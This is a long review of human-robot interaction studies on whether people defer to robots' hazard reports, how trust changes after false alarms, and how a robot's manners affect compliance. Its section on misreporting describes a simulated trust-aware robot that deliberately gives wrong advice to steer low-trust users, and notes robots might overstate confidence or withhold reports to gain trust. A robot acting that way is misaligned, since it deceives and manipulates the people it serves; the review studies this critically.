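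Participants were also less willing to change an answer from "ally" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "ally", even though Holbrook and colleagues had told them that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths. They seem to have wanted better evidence before killing someone than before holding fire.

### Did the robot's body or human likeness matter?

About half of the participants in Experiment 1 sat two metres from a life-sized humanoid robot that moved its face, arms and body. The rest saw the same robot projected on a screen at the same height and about the same distance. Physical presence did not significantly affect people's confidence, their missile decisions or how often they reversed their answers, although they rated the physical robot as slightly more intelligent.

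The confidence interval for reversals is wide. Measured in odds, physical presence could have made the robot's influence anything from four times weaker to three times stronger. A life-sized projection that talks and gestures may also provide most of what a physical body does. We can therefore learn little from this comparison about how a robot in the room differs from a message on a phone.

Holbrook and colleagues suspected that the robot's very human appearance had hidden any effect of its body, so they tested human likeness in Experiment 2. They recruited 423 Americans online and gave each one of three virtual robots. The first was the humanoid from Experiment 1. The second was a box-like machine with cameras that had the same voice and reacted in the same way to people's choices. The third looked like the second but gave its opinions as text and did not react.

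| Virtual robot | Reversals when it disagreed |
|---|---|
| Talking humanoid | 67.9% |
| Talking machine | 68.9% |
| Machine with a text box | 65.1% |

Holbrook and colleagues report a modest effect of humanlike interaction. The gap of 2.8 percentage points between the humanoid and the text box amounts to one extra reversal for every six participants. With about 140 people in each group and six disagreements per person, chance alone would often produce a gap that large. The paper's significant result is instead about how much more often people reversed after disagreement than after agreement, so it also depends on the few times people changed their minds after the robot had agreed with them.

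The two talking robots put some social pressure on participants by thanking them for changing their minds or repeating that the robot still disagreed. The text box did neither, but people gave way to it almost two-thirds of the time. Most of the deference was therefore probably a response to the opinion itself, not to how the robot delivered it. A robot's appearance may have more influence in tasks other than remembering symbols.

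In Experiment 2, participants' first answers were right 65.0% of the time, and accuracy fell to 41.3% when the robot disagreed. The 41.3% figure is hard to reconcile with the others. If people had reversed 67.3% of their answers (the average across the three groups) regardless of which were right, accuracy would have fallen only to about 45%. The lower figure implies that they reversed right answers more often than wrong ones, but in the paper's statistical model, the opposite is true. First answers may have been less accurate than average in the disagreement rounds. The reversal rates do not depend on this, but the 24-point drop in accuracy may overstate the harm the robot did.

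### A robot that contradicts someone's memory

A robot that reminds someone to take medicine may contradict that person's memory of the schedule. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) studied this conflict with 176 people recruited online. Each watched a video, filmed from the user's point of view, of a talking Furhat robot that managed a family's health records. In the video, the user comes home from a mindfulness session and asks the robot to record it. The robot does so, then announces that it is 4 p.m. and time for the user's medicine. The user remembers the medicine being due at 5 p.m.

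The researchers made four versions of the video, varying whether the robot was sociable or curt and how it responded to the user's doubts. In two versions, it gave a detailed explanation from its records, including that someone had used a family-sharing account on an iPad and that the latest schedule listed 4 p.m. In the other two, it just stated the time. Participants imagined themselves as the user and said whether they would take the medicine, and when.

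Of the 176 participants, 113 chose the robot's time and 53 chose the remembered time. One would not take the medicine, and nine gave other answers. When asked for the most likely cause of the conflict, 63 blamed the user, usually for misremembering or for changing the schedule and forgetting. Another 35 blamed the robot, 35 thought someone else had altered the robot's information, and 16 suspected a clock change or a different time zone.

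The explanation strongly affected whom people blamed.

| Most likely cause of the conflict | Robot gave no explanation | Robot explained its records | Chose the robot's time (both groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's mistake | 50% | 22% | 87% |
| The robot's fault | 20% | 19% | 46% |
| Someone altered the information | 5% | 35% | 34% |

People who thought that someone had altered the schedule were much less likely to follow the robot than people who blamed the user's memory. This suggests that the explanation should reduce deference. Without it, 61 of 88 people (69%) chose the robot's time, compared with 52 of 88 (59%) with it. Wang and colleagues found no significant effect of transparency and concluded that people overtrusted the robot either way. But with groups of this size, the data are compatible with anything from a small rise in deference to a drop of more than 20 percentage points.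 If transparency affected decisions only by changing whom people blamed, the figures in the table imply a drop of about 15 points, which the study could easily have missed.

Even so, most people who heard the explanation still chose the robot's time. This may be because the explanation let them trace how the schedule had changed but gave them no independent evidence that the change was right. A partner might have entered a doctor's new instructions or edited the wrong person's reminder. Wang and colleagues suggest another reason, that accepting a machine's instructions takes less effort than questioning them.

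How much of this was overtrust is also debatable. The researchers counted people as overtrusting if they suspected a malfunction or outside interference and followed the robot anyway. But their category of robot-related causes included updated settings, which may well be correct. Some participants may also have thought an hour's difference was unimportant.

The evidence on the user's side was unusually weak. Participants had only heard that a fictional person remembered taking the pill at 5 p.m., so they couldn't tell how clear that memory was. Someone who has taken a pill at five every day for a year might be much harder to persuade.

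The questionnaire did not list checking among the possible answers. In a real kitchen, a sensible person might read the pharmacy label, look up the doctor's instructions or ask her partner about the iPad. Some participants may have described a check like this under "other", but the study recorded only an intended choice on someone else's behalf and did not measure verification or action.

People's trust ratings were barely related to their choices. Those who chose the robot's time rated its performance at 4.7 on a scale from 0 to 7, and those who chose the time they remembered rated it at 4.3, a difference that was not significant.

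### A threat report that does not fit the scene

Lin, Panganiban and colleagues (2022) varied the visible evidence in *Trust in the Danger Zone*. They had 118 psychology students play a soldier who travels ahead of a motorcade with a robot, looking for threats in a virtual town. At each of 24 stops, the students looked around for about 20 seconds, then read a text message in which the robot classified the place as safe or threatening and gave a reason.

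The researchers designed the scenes to contain few, some or many signs of danger. In the calmest scenes, the buildings were new, one object looked suspicious and one person seemed angry. The most dangerous scenes had broken or boarded-up windows, fire or smoke, abandoned packages and people who looked ready to riot. Students rated how confident they were in the robot's assessment and how likely they were to act on its advice, both on a scale from 1 to 5.

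Average trust was about 4 when the robot's message matched the scene, such as "safe" for a calm street, and about 2.5 when it clashed. The students therefore neither accepted every message nor dismissed the robot when it contradicted what they saw. Lin and colleagues say this is broadly what one would expect if people combined both sources of evidence in a Bayesian way. The ratings can't show whether the students weighted the two correctly, because nobody told the students how accurate the robot was, and broken windows are only indirect evidence of an attack.

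The figure of 2.5 is also less reliable than you would expect from the number of students, because the robot clearly contradicted only two of the 24 scenes. It called one calm street threatening and one dangerous street safe. Any odd feature of either scene could have affected the result. The researchers made most of the robot's messages fit the scenes because they worried that frequent contradictions would destroy trust in it.

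The kind of evidence the robot used made a smaller difference. For half of the students, it reported physical measurements, such as traces of chemicals or the shape of a weapon in an X-ray image. For the others, it inferred people's emotions and intentions from signs such as breathing, language or posture. When the robot called a calm street threatening, students trusted it somewhat more if it relied on physical measurements. This is reasonable, because students could judge for themselves whether people looked angry but could not see traces of chemicals. However, the effect was weak, and the comparison involves a single scene.

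Students could view each scene again up to three times, without the robot's message, before answering. Of the four studies, only this one let people easily return to their own evidence. Looking again could help students notice something they had missed, such as a bag, but could not show them anything hidden from view. The analysis covers the students' ratings but not how often they looked again, so we cannot tell whether they checked more when the robot contradicted them.

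The ratings also provide limited evidence on whether fear makes people follow robots. Students felt more anxious in the more dangerous scenes, but their anxiety was unrelated to how much they trusted the robot. They were only moderately anxious, though, and a virtual street is much less frightening than a smoke-filled hallway.

### How much difference does a person's own evidence make?

Each study allows a comparison between people with weaker and stronger reasons to doubt the robot.

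| Situation | Weaker reason to doubt the robot | Stronger reason to doubt the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Staged fire | Unknown exit: all 26 followed | Dark, blocked room: a few people, some of whom refused |
| Drone task, Experiment 1 | First answer wrong: about 72% reversed | First answer right: about 53% reversed |
| Medicine reminder | Blamed the user: 87% chose the robot's time | Blamed someone's alteration: 34% chose the robot's time |
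| Virtual patrol | Message matched the scene: trust of about 4 out of 5 | Message clashed with the scene: trust of about 2.5 |

People deferred less to the robot when they had better reason to doubt it. The agreement across such different tasks supports this conclusion, but each comparison has weaknesses. In the drone and medicine studies, people were not randomly assigned to have a good memory or to blame a family member, so those who doubted the robot may have differed in other ways. Lin and colleagues controlled the evidence people saw, but they measured ratings rather than behavior and included only two cases where the robot clearly contradicted that evidence. In the staged fire, the numbers were very small.

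People also respond to how strong their evidence feels, which may differ from how strong it is. In the drone task, they gave up about half of their right answers, presumably because many of those had felt like guesses. The robot's disagreement lowered confidence by about nine points even among people who kept their first answer. A confident robot could therefore talk someone out of a correct observation simply because she underestimated her evidence.

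A woman who can see the oven dial from her chair has much better evidence than most of these participants, who had to judge an unfamiliar exit, a symbol they had seen for less than a second, a stranger's memory or the mood of a street. The high rates of deference in those trials are therefore a poor guide to what she would do. Only the dark room came close to a plain contradiction between the robot and what people could see, and too few people faced it to estimate how many would obey.

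If the oven is out of sight, she can go and look. Participants in the drone task could not check for themselves, and the medicine questionnaire did not include checking as an answer. Those results show whom people believe when they have to choose between the robot and themselves, but not how many would accept the robot's report if they could walk a short distance and check.

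## How do false alarms and missed hazards change trust over time?

How people respond to a robot's hazard report depends partly on how its earlier reports turned out. Most researchers who study this ask people to rate their trust after each report, so they measure changes in attitude more often than whether people act on the reports or check them.

### Searching a town for gunmen

Many of these studies use a simulated reconnaissance mission in which a robot or drone scans each site, then reports the danger or recommends whether to use protection. The protection, either heavy gear or an armoured robot, takes time to use but prevents injury. The participant then enters the site, with or without protection, and sees whether there was a threat. The scenario grew out of a 2016 study by Wang, Pynadath and Hill on robots' explanations.

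In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) had 45 people search 100 houses with a drone that recommended whether to use an armoured robot. The researchers told participants that the drone was imperfect but not how often it was wrong. After each house, participants used a slider to rate their trust in the drone's recommendations. Their trust tended to rise when following the recommendation gave a better result than doing the opposite, and to fall when it gave a worse one.

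In a 2024 experiment, Bhat and colleagues gave 24 students three missions of 40 sites each, with threats at 23 of the sites. Students' trust averaged 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the robot that adapted to each student's priorities, compared with 0.42 and 0.45 for two robots that kept their own priorities. Students also chose the recommended action at about 36 sites with the adaptive robot and at 28 or 29 with the others. They made similar choices with all three robots, so they agreed more often with the adaptive robot because its advice was closer to what they would have done anyway, not because they had become more compliant. Their performance did not differ significantly between robots, probably because they could usually decide for themselves from a drone's threat estimate.

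*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) reports two experiments with 54 participants in total, apparently including these 24. When the robot started with a good estimate of what people generally want, adapting to each person brought no clear benefit. Without that estimate, the robot could lose trust even if it was right about the threats, because people disliked the trade-off it recommended.

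### Trust as a running score

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat trust as a running score of the robot's successes and failures. In their model, trust follows a Beta distribution, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β. A success adds an amount *w*ₛ to α, and a failure adds an amount *w*f to β. The predicted trust is the mean of the distribution:

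trust = α / (α + β)

Each person has their own starting values of α and β and their own *w*ₛ and *w*f. Suppose, for example, that α starts at 8 and β at 2, and that each success adds 1 to α and each failure adds 3 to β.

| Event | α | β | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| One failure | 8 | 5 | 0.62 |
| 12 successes | 20 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Another failure | 20 | 8 | 0.71 |
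| 12 more successes | 32 | 8 | 0.80 |

The second failure lowers trust by less than the first because the person has more experience with the robot. But trust takes 12 successes to return to 0.80 after each failure, because it is 0.80 only when α is four times β. In the careful household, the robot gives about seven true oven reports a year. Twelve would take more than a year and a half, and the robot would give about 30 false reports in that time.

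If the robot succeeds a constant share *r* of the time, trust eventually settles at

*rw*ₛ / (*rw*ₛ + (1 − *r*)*w*f)

With the numbers above, trust in a robot that is right 80% of the time ends up at 0.57. To keep trust at 0.80, the robot must be right 92% of the time.

These predictions depend on what the person counts as a success. Over 1,000 evenings in the careful household, the robot gives 19 true reports and 49 false ones. If the woman judges the robot only by its reports, her trust settles at about 0.11. If she also counts each correct silence as a success and each miss as a failure, it settles at about 0.86. Nothing in the model determines which way she will count.

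People may also count good advice as a failure. Bhat and colleagues found this in a simulation where both the person and the robot were extremely cautious. Although they had the same priorities, trust was low because the simulated person judged each recommendation by its outcome. Suppose that 30% of sites contain a threat and that both think protection is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 10%. If neither can tell the sites apart, the robot should recommend protection at all of them. But the person finds no threat at 70% of the sites and counts each of those recommendations as a failure. With the same illustrative numbers, her trust would fall to about 0.13, even though she would have agreed with every recommendation beforehand.

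### How well does the model predict real people?

Guo and Yang tested their model on data from 39 people who each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones. Participants steered the drones with a joystick and searched the drones' images for threats, but could see the display for only one task at a time. The drones warned of danger with an accuracy of 70%, 80% or 90%. Participants could check a warning by looking at the images, but the analysis used only their trust ratings.

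Guo and Yang predicted each person's ratings from the drones' record, the other 38 people's data and that person's own ratings from the first 10 trials and every tenth trial after that. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two older models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139, but Guo and Yang had removed the information about people's behaviour that those models can normally use. They did not report a comparison with the simplest method, which is to assume that trust has stayed the same since the last rating.

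For most participants, failures changed trust more than successes did. People generally started with a positive view of the drones. The model worked less well in the reconnaissance mission, where Bhat and colleagues (2022) reported an error of 0.127 even though they updated the model with a new rating every five sites.

Both studies sorted participants into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" changed their trust roughly as the model predicts, "oscillators" swung up and down unpredictably, and "disbelievers" reported low trust throughout. Four of the 39 participants in the drone study almost always reported very low trust. People like this might not regain trust after 12 successes or even 50.

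In the 2022 study, disbelievers had expected less from automation before the mission than the other two types had. They were also less extroverted than the oscillators, but the other personality differences were weaker. The researchers compared several traits among only 45 people, so these results need to be replicated before anyone uses a personality test to predict who will ignore a robot.

### Does a false alarm also make people doubt the robot's silence?

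The Beta model has a single trust score, which falls by the same amount after a false alarm as after a miss. This is hard to reconcile with Meyer's distinction between compliance, which is acting on a report, and reliance, which is assuming there is no hazard when none is reported. On his account, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley challenged part of this in 2007. They found that students whose aid was prone to false alarms steered worse even while the alarm was silent. They concluded that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses seemed to reduce only reliance.

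One possible explanation is that false alarms are easy to notice and make the whole device seem poor. Another is that the students still trusted that silence meant nothing was wrong, but watched the gauge so they could judge the next alarm quickly. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because steering performance depends on attention as well as trust.

Other evidence for this asymmetry is mixed. It appeared with the "threat" and "no threat" cues that Wiczorek and colleagues tested, but not clearly in the Berlin chemical plant. False alarms therefore probably reduce reliance in some tasks, but may not in all.

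Researchers could test this by giving each person two Beta scores, one for trust in the robot's reports and one for trust in its silence. In an illustrative example where both scores start at 0.80, Meyer's account implies that a false alarm lowers the report score to 0.62 and leaves the silence score unchanged, while Dixon and colleagues' account implies that both fall. The drone experiment included hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences, so its data could show which account fits better. A direct test would also need separate questions about the reports and the silence after each trial, because a single trust rating combines the two.

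In the careful household, if the robot's many false reports make the woman doubt its silence too, she will often check the oven before bed. If they reduce only her compliance, she may ignore its reports but still go to bed without checking on evenings when it reports nothing.

### When nobody learns whether the warning was true

In the reconnaissance mission, participants learn the truth at every site, whatever they decide. The 2024 version displayed it beside the trust slider, along with the recommendation and the student's choice. People outside the laboratory often get no such feedback. Someone who leaves a building because a robot reports gas may never hear whether there was any. If someone else stays and nothing happens, the report may have been false, or the gas may have dispersed. People may also never learn that the robot missed a hazard if the hazard does no harm.

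Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model assumes people learn immediately whether a report was true. Someone who doesn't might leave her trust unchanged or count every uneventful evacuation as a success. In the illustrative example, a robot gives ten reports, three of them true. Someone who learns all ten results ends with a trust of 0.32, while someone who evacuates each time and credits the robot with keeping her safe ends with 0.90.

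Low trust can also persist because a person who has stopped responding to a robot's reports sees fewer of the successes that might change her mind, but she may hear about them from someone else. *TIP* (2023) describes an experiment in which pairs of people worked with two drones for 15 sessions of 10 locations each. After each session, they told each other how much they trusted the drone they had just used, then revised their trust in the drone their partner had used. In a home, one person's complaint about a false report could therefore reduce another's trust in the robot, even if the complaint was unfair.

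The clearest recent evidence on missing feedback comes from a study of chatbot advice that involved no robots or hazards. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. On the first four, the researchers made the assistant argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. The instructions warned students that the assistant might be wrong and asked them not to look anything up. The table shows the share of students who ended up choosing the assistant's answer to the fifth question.

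| Fifth question | Feedback after each question | Assistant previously always right | Assistant previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student was unsure (Experiment 1, 123 students) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student was unsure (Experiment 2, 128 students) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student was confident and right (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student was confident and right (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

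Students who got feedback became much less likely to accept answers from an assistant that had been wrong, but the assistant's record made no significant difference to whether students without feedback accepted its answers. Experiment 3 is the strongest test because the researchers randomly decided which of the 420 students would get feedback. In Experiment 2, students without feedback rated the always-wrong assistant as wrong more often than the always-right one, but this did not affect how they responded to the fifth question.

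Acceptance was high from the start and fell only when students learned of errors. This fits Guo and Yang's finding that drone users started with positive attitudes. It also suggests that people accept a new assistant before they have evidence that it is reliable.

In Experiment 3, some students got a one-line hint instead of a conversation. After four errors with feedback, 6% of them accepted the hint, compared with 21% of students in the conversation group who accepted the answer the assistant argued for. A robot that can argue for a false report may therefore be harder to dismiss than an alarm with an equally bad record.

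The students could not check the answers and had only five conversations, so the results don't show how long a household would keep believing a faulty robot. The woman can find out whether the robot was right by walking to the kitchen before anyone changes the oven's setting.

### Can a robot regain trust after a mistake?

A robot can try to regain trust by working well or by talking about its mistakes. Alhaji, Prilla and Rausch (2021), in *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration*, tested both with 32 people who wore a mixed-reality headset and dismantled car batteries with a virtual robot arm. In one run, the robot removed every screw. In another, it failed on rusty screws and finally hit a battery, causing a virtual explosion. Half the participants had the reliable run first.

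Trust fell more sharply than it grew, but it recovered well. People who had the reliable run second, after the explosion, finished it with a trust of 5.9 out of 7. Those who had it first finished it at 6.1, and with 16 people in each group, a difference that small could easily be chance. The recovery took only five batteries, perhaps because people treated the second run as a fresh start. After a household robot gives a false report, people have no equally clear point at which to start afresh, unless someone repairs the robot or updates its software.

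In a later phase, the robot said "I can" or "I cannot" before trying a rusty screw. When it failed, people kept more trust in it if it had truthfully said "I cannot" than if it had falsely said "I can". When it worked reliably, the accuracy of its statements made no difference. The warnings concerned the robot's own limits, and participants had to let it proceed either way, so the experiment measured trust but not compliance.

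An apology can also help, depending on when the robot gives it. In the 2015 study of trust repair by Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 319 people took part in a simulated office evacuation. An apology, a promise to do better or an extra reason to trust the robot could restore trust if it came when the robot next asked people to follow it, but not if it came immediately after the mistake.

An apology can restore trust in a robot that has not improved. In *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette, 2021), players of an online search-and-rescue game decided each round whether to use a robot's findings before seeing how good they were. One robot lowered the team's score every round, but after it apologised and promised to do better, the number of players who used its findings rose from 10 to 18. Another robot did well every round, but after it said it would be unable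 to identify targets accurately, the number fell from 23 to 13. Players took about two rounds to start ignoring such messages. If they had never seen the scores, they would have had little reason to stop believing them. The samples were small and the results preliminary, but the study measured whether people used the robot's findings as well as how they rated it.

### How a robot could gain by misreporting

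A robot that can predict how much someone trusts it can choose its reports for their effect on that person. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) showed how this could lead a robot to misreport. Their study was a computer simulation of a 15-site reconnaissance mission, with no human participants.

The result depends on what people do when they don't trust the robot. In the "disuse" model, they ignore its advice and decide for themselves. In the "reverse psychology" model, they do the opposite of what it recommends. Suppose trust is 0.2 and the robot detects a gunman. If it recommends protective gear, a person who uses reverse psychology puts the gear on only 20% of the time. If it says she doesn't need the gear, she puts it on 80% of the time, so a robot designed to protect her would give the wrong advice.

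She then enters the site, finds the gunman and counts the advice as a failure. Her trust falls further, which makes her more likely to do the opposite of what the robot advises next time. Very low trust is as useful to the robot as very high trust, because both make her predictable. Since failures change trust faster than successes, when her trust starts near 0.5 the robot does better by lowering it than by raising it.

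Guo and colleagues proposed giving the robot a bonus whenever its recommendation matched whether a threat was present and so raised trust. The bonus is large at the first sites and shrinks almost to nothing by the last. With this bonus, the robot gave honest advice in most situations while several sites remained. At the last site, it would still misreport to someone with low trust because it had no future trust to gain.

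The remedy had almost no effect on performance when trust started at 0.67. When trust started at 0.33 and the person used reverse psychology, an accurate robot's average mission score fell from −768 to −833 with the remedy, and the person's final trust rose only from 0.22 to 0.35.

A more general problem is that the bonus rewards the robot for being right more often than not, which is a poor standard for hazard reports. This did little harm in the simulation, because the mission's rewards made gear worthwhile when the chance of a threat was above about 47%, which is close to the 50% at which recommending gear became the better way to earn the bonus. In the oven example, however, a report is worth acting on even if the oven is only 2% likely to be on. A robot designed to be right as often as possible would not report an oven that was 28% likely to be on, and it would gain her trust by withholding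 the report.

It is also uncertain whether people treat robots this way. The evidence that Guo and colleagues cite for reverse psychology comes from interactions between people. Bhat and colleagues also assumed reverse psychology in their 2022 study, but their later studies used a version of the disuse model. In Guo and colleagues' simulation, the robot had no incentive to misreport to people who ignored it and used their own judgement. Other habits could create one. If a user ignored any report with less than 50% confidence, a robot whose goal was to get her to check the oven could overstate its confidence.

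### Keeping trust good enough for the task

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, argue that robots in search and rescue should aim for enough trust to do the current task, rather than as much as possible. The amount needed changes during a mission. A firefighter might let a robot search an empty building alone but want to decide whether the robot should stop to help a civilian.

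Their framework, which is a proposal rather than an experimental result, lists three ways to close a gap between the trust people have and the trust they need. The robot can build or repair trust, lower trust when its abilities no longer suit the task, or reduce the amount of trust required by handing more control to a person. The robot would estimate trust during the mission from signs such as eye movements or how closely people's movements match its own. Rescue teams often form in a hurry with unfamiliar robots, so they may lack the track record needed for a running score like the one in the Beta model.

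These signs of trust may be poor evidence of whether someone will check a report, since even people's own trust ratings only weakly predict their behaviour. A robot that estimates trust and acts to change it could also manipulate people, as in the reverse psychology simulation. The robot can avoid much of this danger by handing control to the person. For example, if a firefighter doubts a robot's report that a stairwell is blocked, the robot can let her steer its camera and look for herself, without first persuading her that it is reliable.

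## Does a robot's manner, role or appearance change how people treat its warnings?

People may judge a robot by its social framing as well as its record. Social framing means the cues that present an agent as a social partner or as a tool, such as its name, role, manners, stated intentions and appearance. For example, a robot that warns about an oven could be polite or rude, be presented as a friend or an appliance, and have a humanlike face or just a speaker on a box.

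A robot's manner, role or appearance could make people act on more true warnings, for example because they are more willing to get up for a robot they like. It could also make them check false warnings less, because they are more willing to take a likeable robot's word. A study in which every warning is true can detect only the first effect.

An experiment with only true reports cannot show whether a polite robot gets more people to check its reports or to believe them without checking. Suppose that people act on 60% of a blunt robot's true reports and 20% of its false ones, and that politeness raises the first figure to 80%. If more people are checking, they will still act on few false reports. If more people are simply believing the robot, they might act on 60% of the false ones.

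The table applies these invented figures to the careful household, where the robot gives 19 true and 49 false reports in 1,000 evenings. Ignoring a real hazard still loses 1,000, and the totals leave out the effort of checking.

| Robot | True reports acted on | False reports acted on | Total loss if a needless response loses 20 | Total loss if a needless response loses 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
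| Blunt | 60% | 20% | 7,800 | 12,500 |
| Polite, and people look more | 80% | 20% | 4,000 | 8,700 |
| Polite, and people believe more | 80% | 60% | 4,400 | 18,500 |

When a needless response does little harm, as in the oven example, good manners help even if they make people more likely to believe false warnings, because missed hazards cause most of the loss. But the polite robot is worse than the blunt one if a needless response is expensive, as evacuating a large building might be, because people believe more of its false warnings.

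### A polite robot and a rude robot report the same hazards

The experiment behind the oven example tested manners directly. Holthaus and colleagues invited 30 people to the Robot House, the University of Hertfordshire's research home. They showed each person the oven and switchable power sockets in the kitchen, and explained that the robot could tell through sensors whether they were on. Participants then sat in the living room and solved as many sudoku puzzles as they could. They knew that the robot might interrupt them and that they were free to ignore it.

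The robot, a mobile model called Fetch, gave four warnings. It reported that the oven was on, some kitchen sockets were on, some sockets were still on, and finally that a second robot, Pepper, was overheating in the bedroom. Before each warning, it drove off and moved its head as if inspecting the area.

For half of the participants, the robot followed social norms. It kept a comfortable distance when passing, approached from the front with its head up and said "Excuse me?" For the others, it passed too close, approached from behind with its head down and said "Hey!" It welcomed the first group to the house and greeted the second with "Another one, then." The wording of the warnings was the same for both groups.

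Menon gives the share of participants who responded to three of the four warnings.

| Warning | Polite robot | Rude robot |
|---|---|---|
| Oven | 79% | 50% |
| Sockets, second warning | 71% | 31% |
| Second robot overheating | 79% | 56% |

Both accounts say each group had 15 people, but these percentages are impossible with groups of that size. They do fit groups of 14 and 16. If those were the real sizes, 11 people would have responded to the polite robot's oven warning and 8 to the rude robot's. The counts would be 10 and 5 for the second socket warning, and 11 and 9 for the overheating robot.

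Fewer people responded to the second socket warning than to the first. The researchers had turned the sockets back on remotely, so the warning that some were still on was true, but it would have looked like a false alarm to someone who had just switched them off. The University of Hertfordshire's *Social credibility and safety of assistive home companions* interprets the result as evidence that people accept a polite robot's assessment even when it contradicts their own experience. But people who returned to the kitchen may have gone to check whether the robot was right.

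The difference between the groups could also be due to chance. Holthaus and colleagues called the study preliminary and reported only trends, without statistical significance. Even for the second socket warning, where the gap was largest, the inferred counts give a p-value of about .07 on a two-sided exact test. This p-value overstates the evidence because the warning was chosen for having the largest gap.

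The script may have widened the gap, because the rude robot said "Good" when a participant ignored a warning, while the polite robot made no comment. A person who ignored the oven and heard "Good" could reasonably conclude that ignoring the robot was fine. The rude robot also differed from the polite one in distance, position, posture and wording, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

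In the original paper, the differences between participants' ratings of the polite and rude robots were small and not significant. Participants gave the polite robot an average likeability of 3.96 and the rude one 3.58, but they rated the rude one as slightly warmer. Menon nevertheless writes that the questionnaires clearly showed the polite robot to be more socially credible.

### Did rudeness make people check?

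Participants who got up for the polite robot almost always dealt with the hazard. Menon reports that 15% to 20% of participants with the rude robot only looked around, which would be about three people. Those who did switch something off looked around more thoroughly first and took longer on average than participants with the polite robot. According to the University of Hertfordshire, people with the rude robot indicated that they were checking whether it was "right".

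Little other research on social framing has measured anything like checking. If the pattern is real, rudeness made people check more, so good manners may make them check less. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy describes this second effect as one of the project's most notable results.

However, the oven and the sockets really were on, so participants who looked at them and left them on had not found the robot to be wrong. They may have decided that a live socket was harmless, which would be reasonable, since participants rated the sockets as the least dangerous of the three hazards. They may also have assumed, correctly, that the experimenters were watching the oven. Only the warning about the robot overheating could easily have left them in doubt, because the robot's display was hard to read.

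Every warning was true, so checking could not have prevented a mistake, and it is unknown whether the polite robot's users would also have acted on false warnings. Holthaus and colleagues suggest that participants may have responded more to the polite robot because they liked it and wanted to interact with it, or because they trusted its judgement over their own. Only the second explanation would be a reason to expect less checking.

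After seven years, the best experiment on whether a household robot's manners affect how people treat its warnings is still a pilot. The researchers intended to run a larger study, using the pilot's results to calculate how many participants it would need. The university's project page lists only the pilot and an earlier position paper, Menon and Holthaus's *Does A Loss of Social Credibility Impact Robot Safety?*, which proposed the link between manners and safety.

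### Tone, fear and bad manners

A robot's manner seems to affect whether people comply with other requests. *A Matter of Height* (2025) describes a 2012 experiment by Moshkina in which a robot asked people to evacuate. People responded earlier and faster when the robot expressed nervousness and fear, particularly through nonverbal cues.

A robot's apparent fear gives people information only if it varies with the danger. People can use a robot's trembling to estimate the risk if it trembles when a fire is 90% likely but not when a fire is 5% likely. Trembling at every warning adds urgency without evidence. Evacuating faster helps when there is a fire, but it also leaves people less time to notice a false alarm. Researchers can't tell from evacuation speed alone whether people understood the danger better or spent less time thinking.

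*Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews other experiments on compliance. People complied more when a robot's tone matched the seriousness of the task, when it used negative rather than positive language, and when it appealed to emotion rather than logic. These techniques might help a robot get people to leave a building quickly, but they would not make the robot any more accurate. The review also notes that a robot's credibility had no demonstrated effect on compliance.

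Impoliteness from a robot does not always put people off, and politeness can irritate them if it makes the robot hard to understand. *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* (2025) describes a card-game experiment in which a robot cheated, insulted people or swore. Cheating and insults left people with lasting negative feelings, but they found the swearing amusing. When 200 people recruited online judged how robots should object to instructions, some found indirect wording uncanny or annoying. "You may want to think about the kitchen" is gentler than "The oven is on", but it doesn't tell the listener what to check.

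Robots that plan with AI models may also break social norms without anyone intending it. The benchmark *NormAct* (2026) tests whether such planners respect unspoken norms while doing ordinary tasks. Without a hint, the planners complied with the norm of avoiding private rooms in only 0.7% of cases. A specific cue raised this to 71.3%. For washing used dishes, the planners reached the ordinary goal more than 60% of the time but never followed the relevant norm without a hint. A cue raised compliance only to 42.7%.

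If the Robot House trend is real, people may ignore warnings from a robot that keeps entering their bedrooms. But a robot that detects smoke in a bedroom ought to go in. *NormAct* found that planners often struggled to satisfy both a norm and the ordinary goal, even when a cue had made the norm clear. A robot that warns people of hazards would face this problem regularly, because warning someone usually means interrupting them.

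### Job titles, authority and teammates

A robot's role can be just a label, such as the "Emergency Guide Robot" sign in the staged fire. The researchers didn't test the same robot without the sign, so the sign's effect is unknown.

Experiments that varied authority have produced conflicting results. According to *A Matter of Height*, Saunderson and Nejat found in 2021 that people were more willing to follow a robot's requests when it was introduced as a peer than as an authority figure. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* cites another experiment, in which people worked with both a human and a robot and were influenced more by whichever had authority. It also cites Jois and Wagner, who found that people were less likely to comply with punishments administered by a robot and might not accept its authority to punish.

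One way to reconcile these results is to separate the authority to give orders from the authority that comes from knowledge. People may resent a robot that acts as their supervisor and still listen to one that they believe has seen the fire. A hazard report depends mainly on the authority that comes from knowledge. If this explanation is right, people would be more likely to heed a robot that says "I have just been in the kitchen and the oven is on" than one that says "I am your safety supervisor". The statement about the oven would also give them something to check. None of these experiments tested that comparison.

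Describing a robot as a teammate instead of a tool could also affect how people treat its warnings. In the virtual street patrol study, researchers expected the robot's messages about emotions and intentions to make students see it as a teammate, and its physical measurements to make them see it as an advanced machine.

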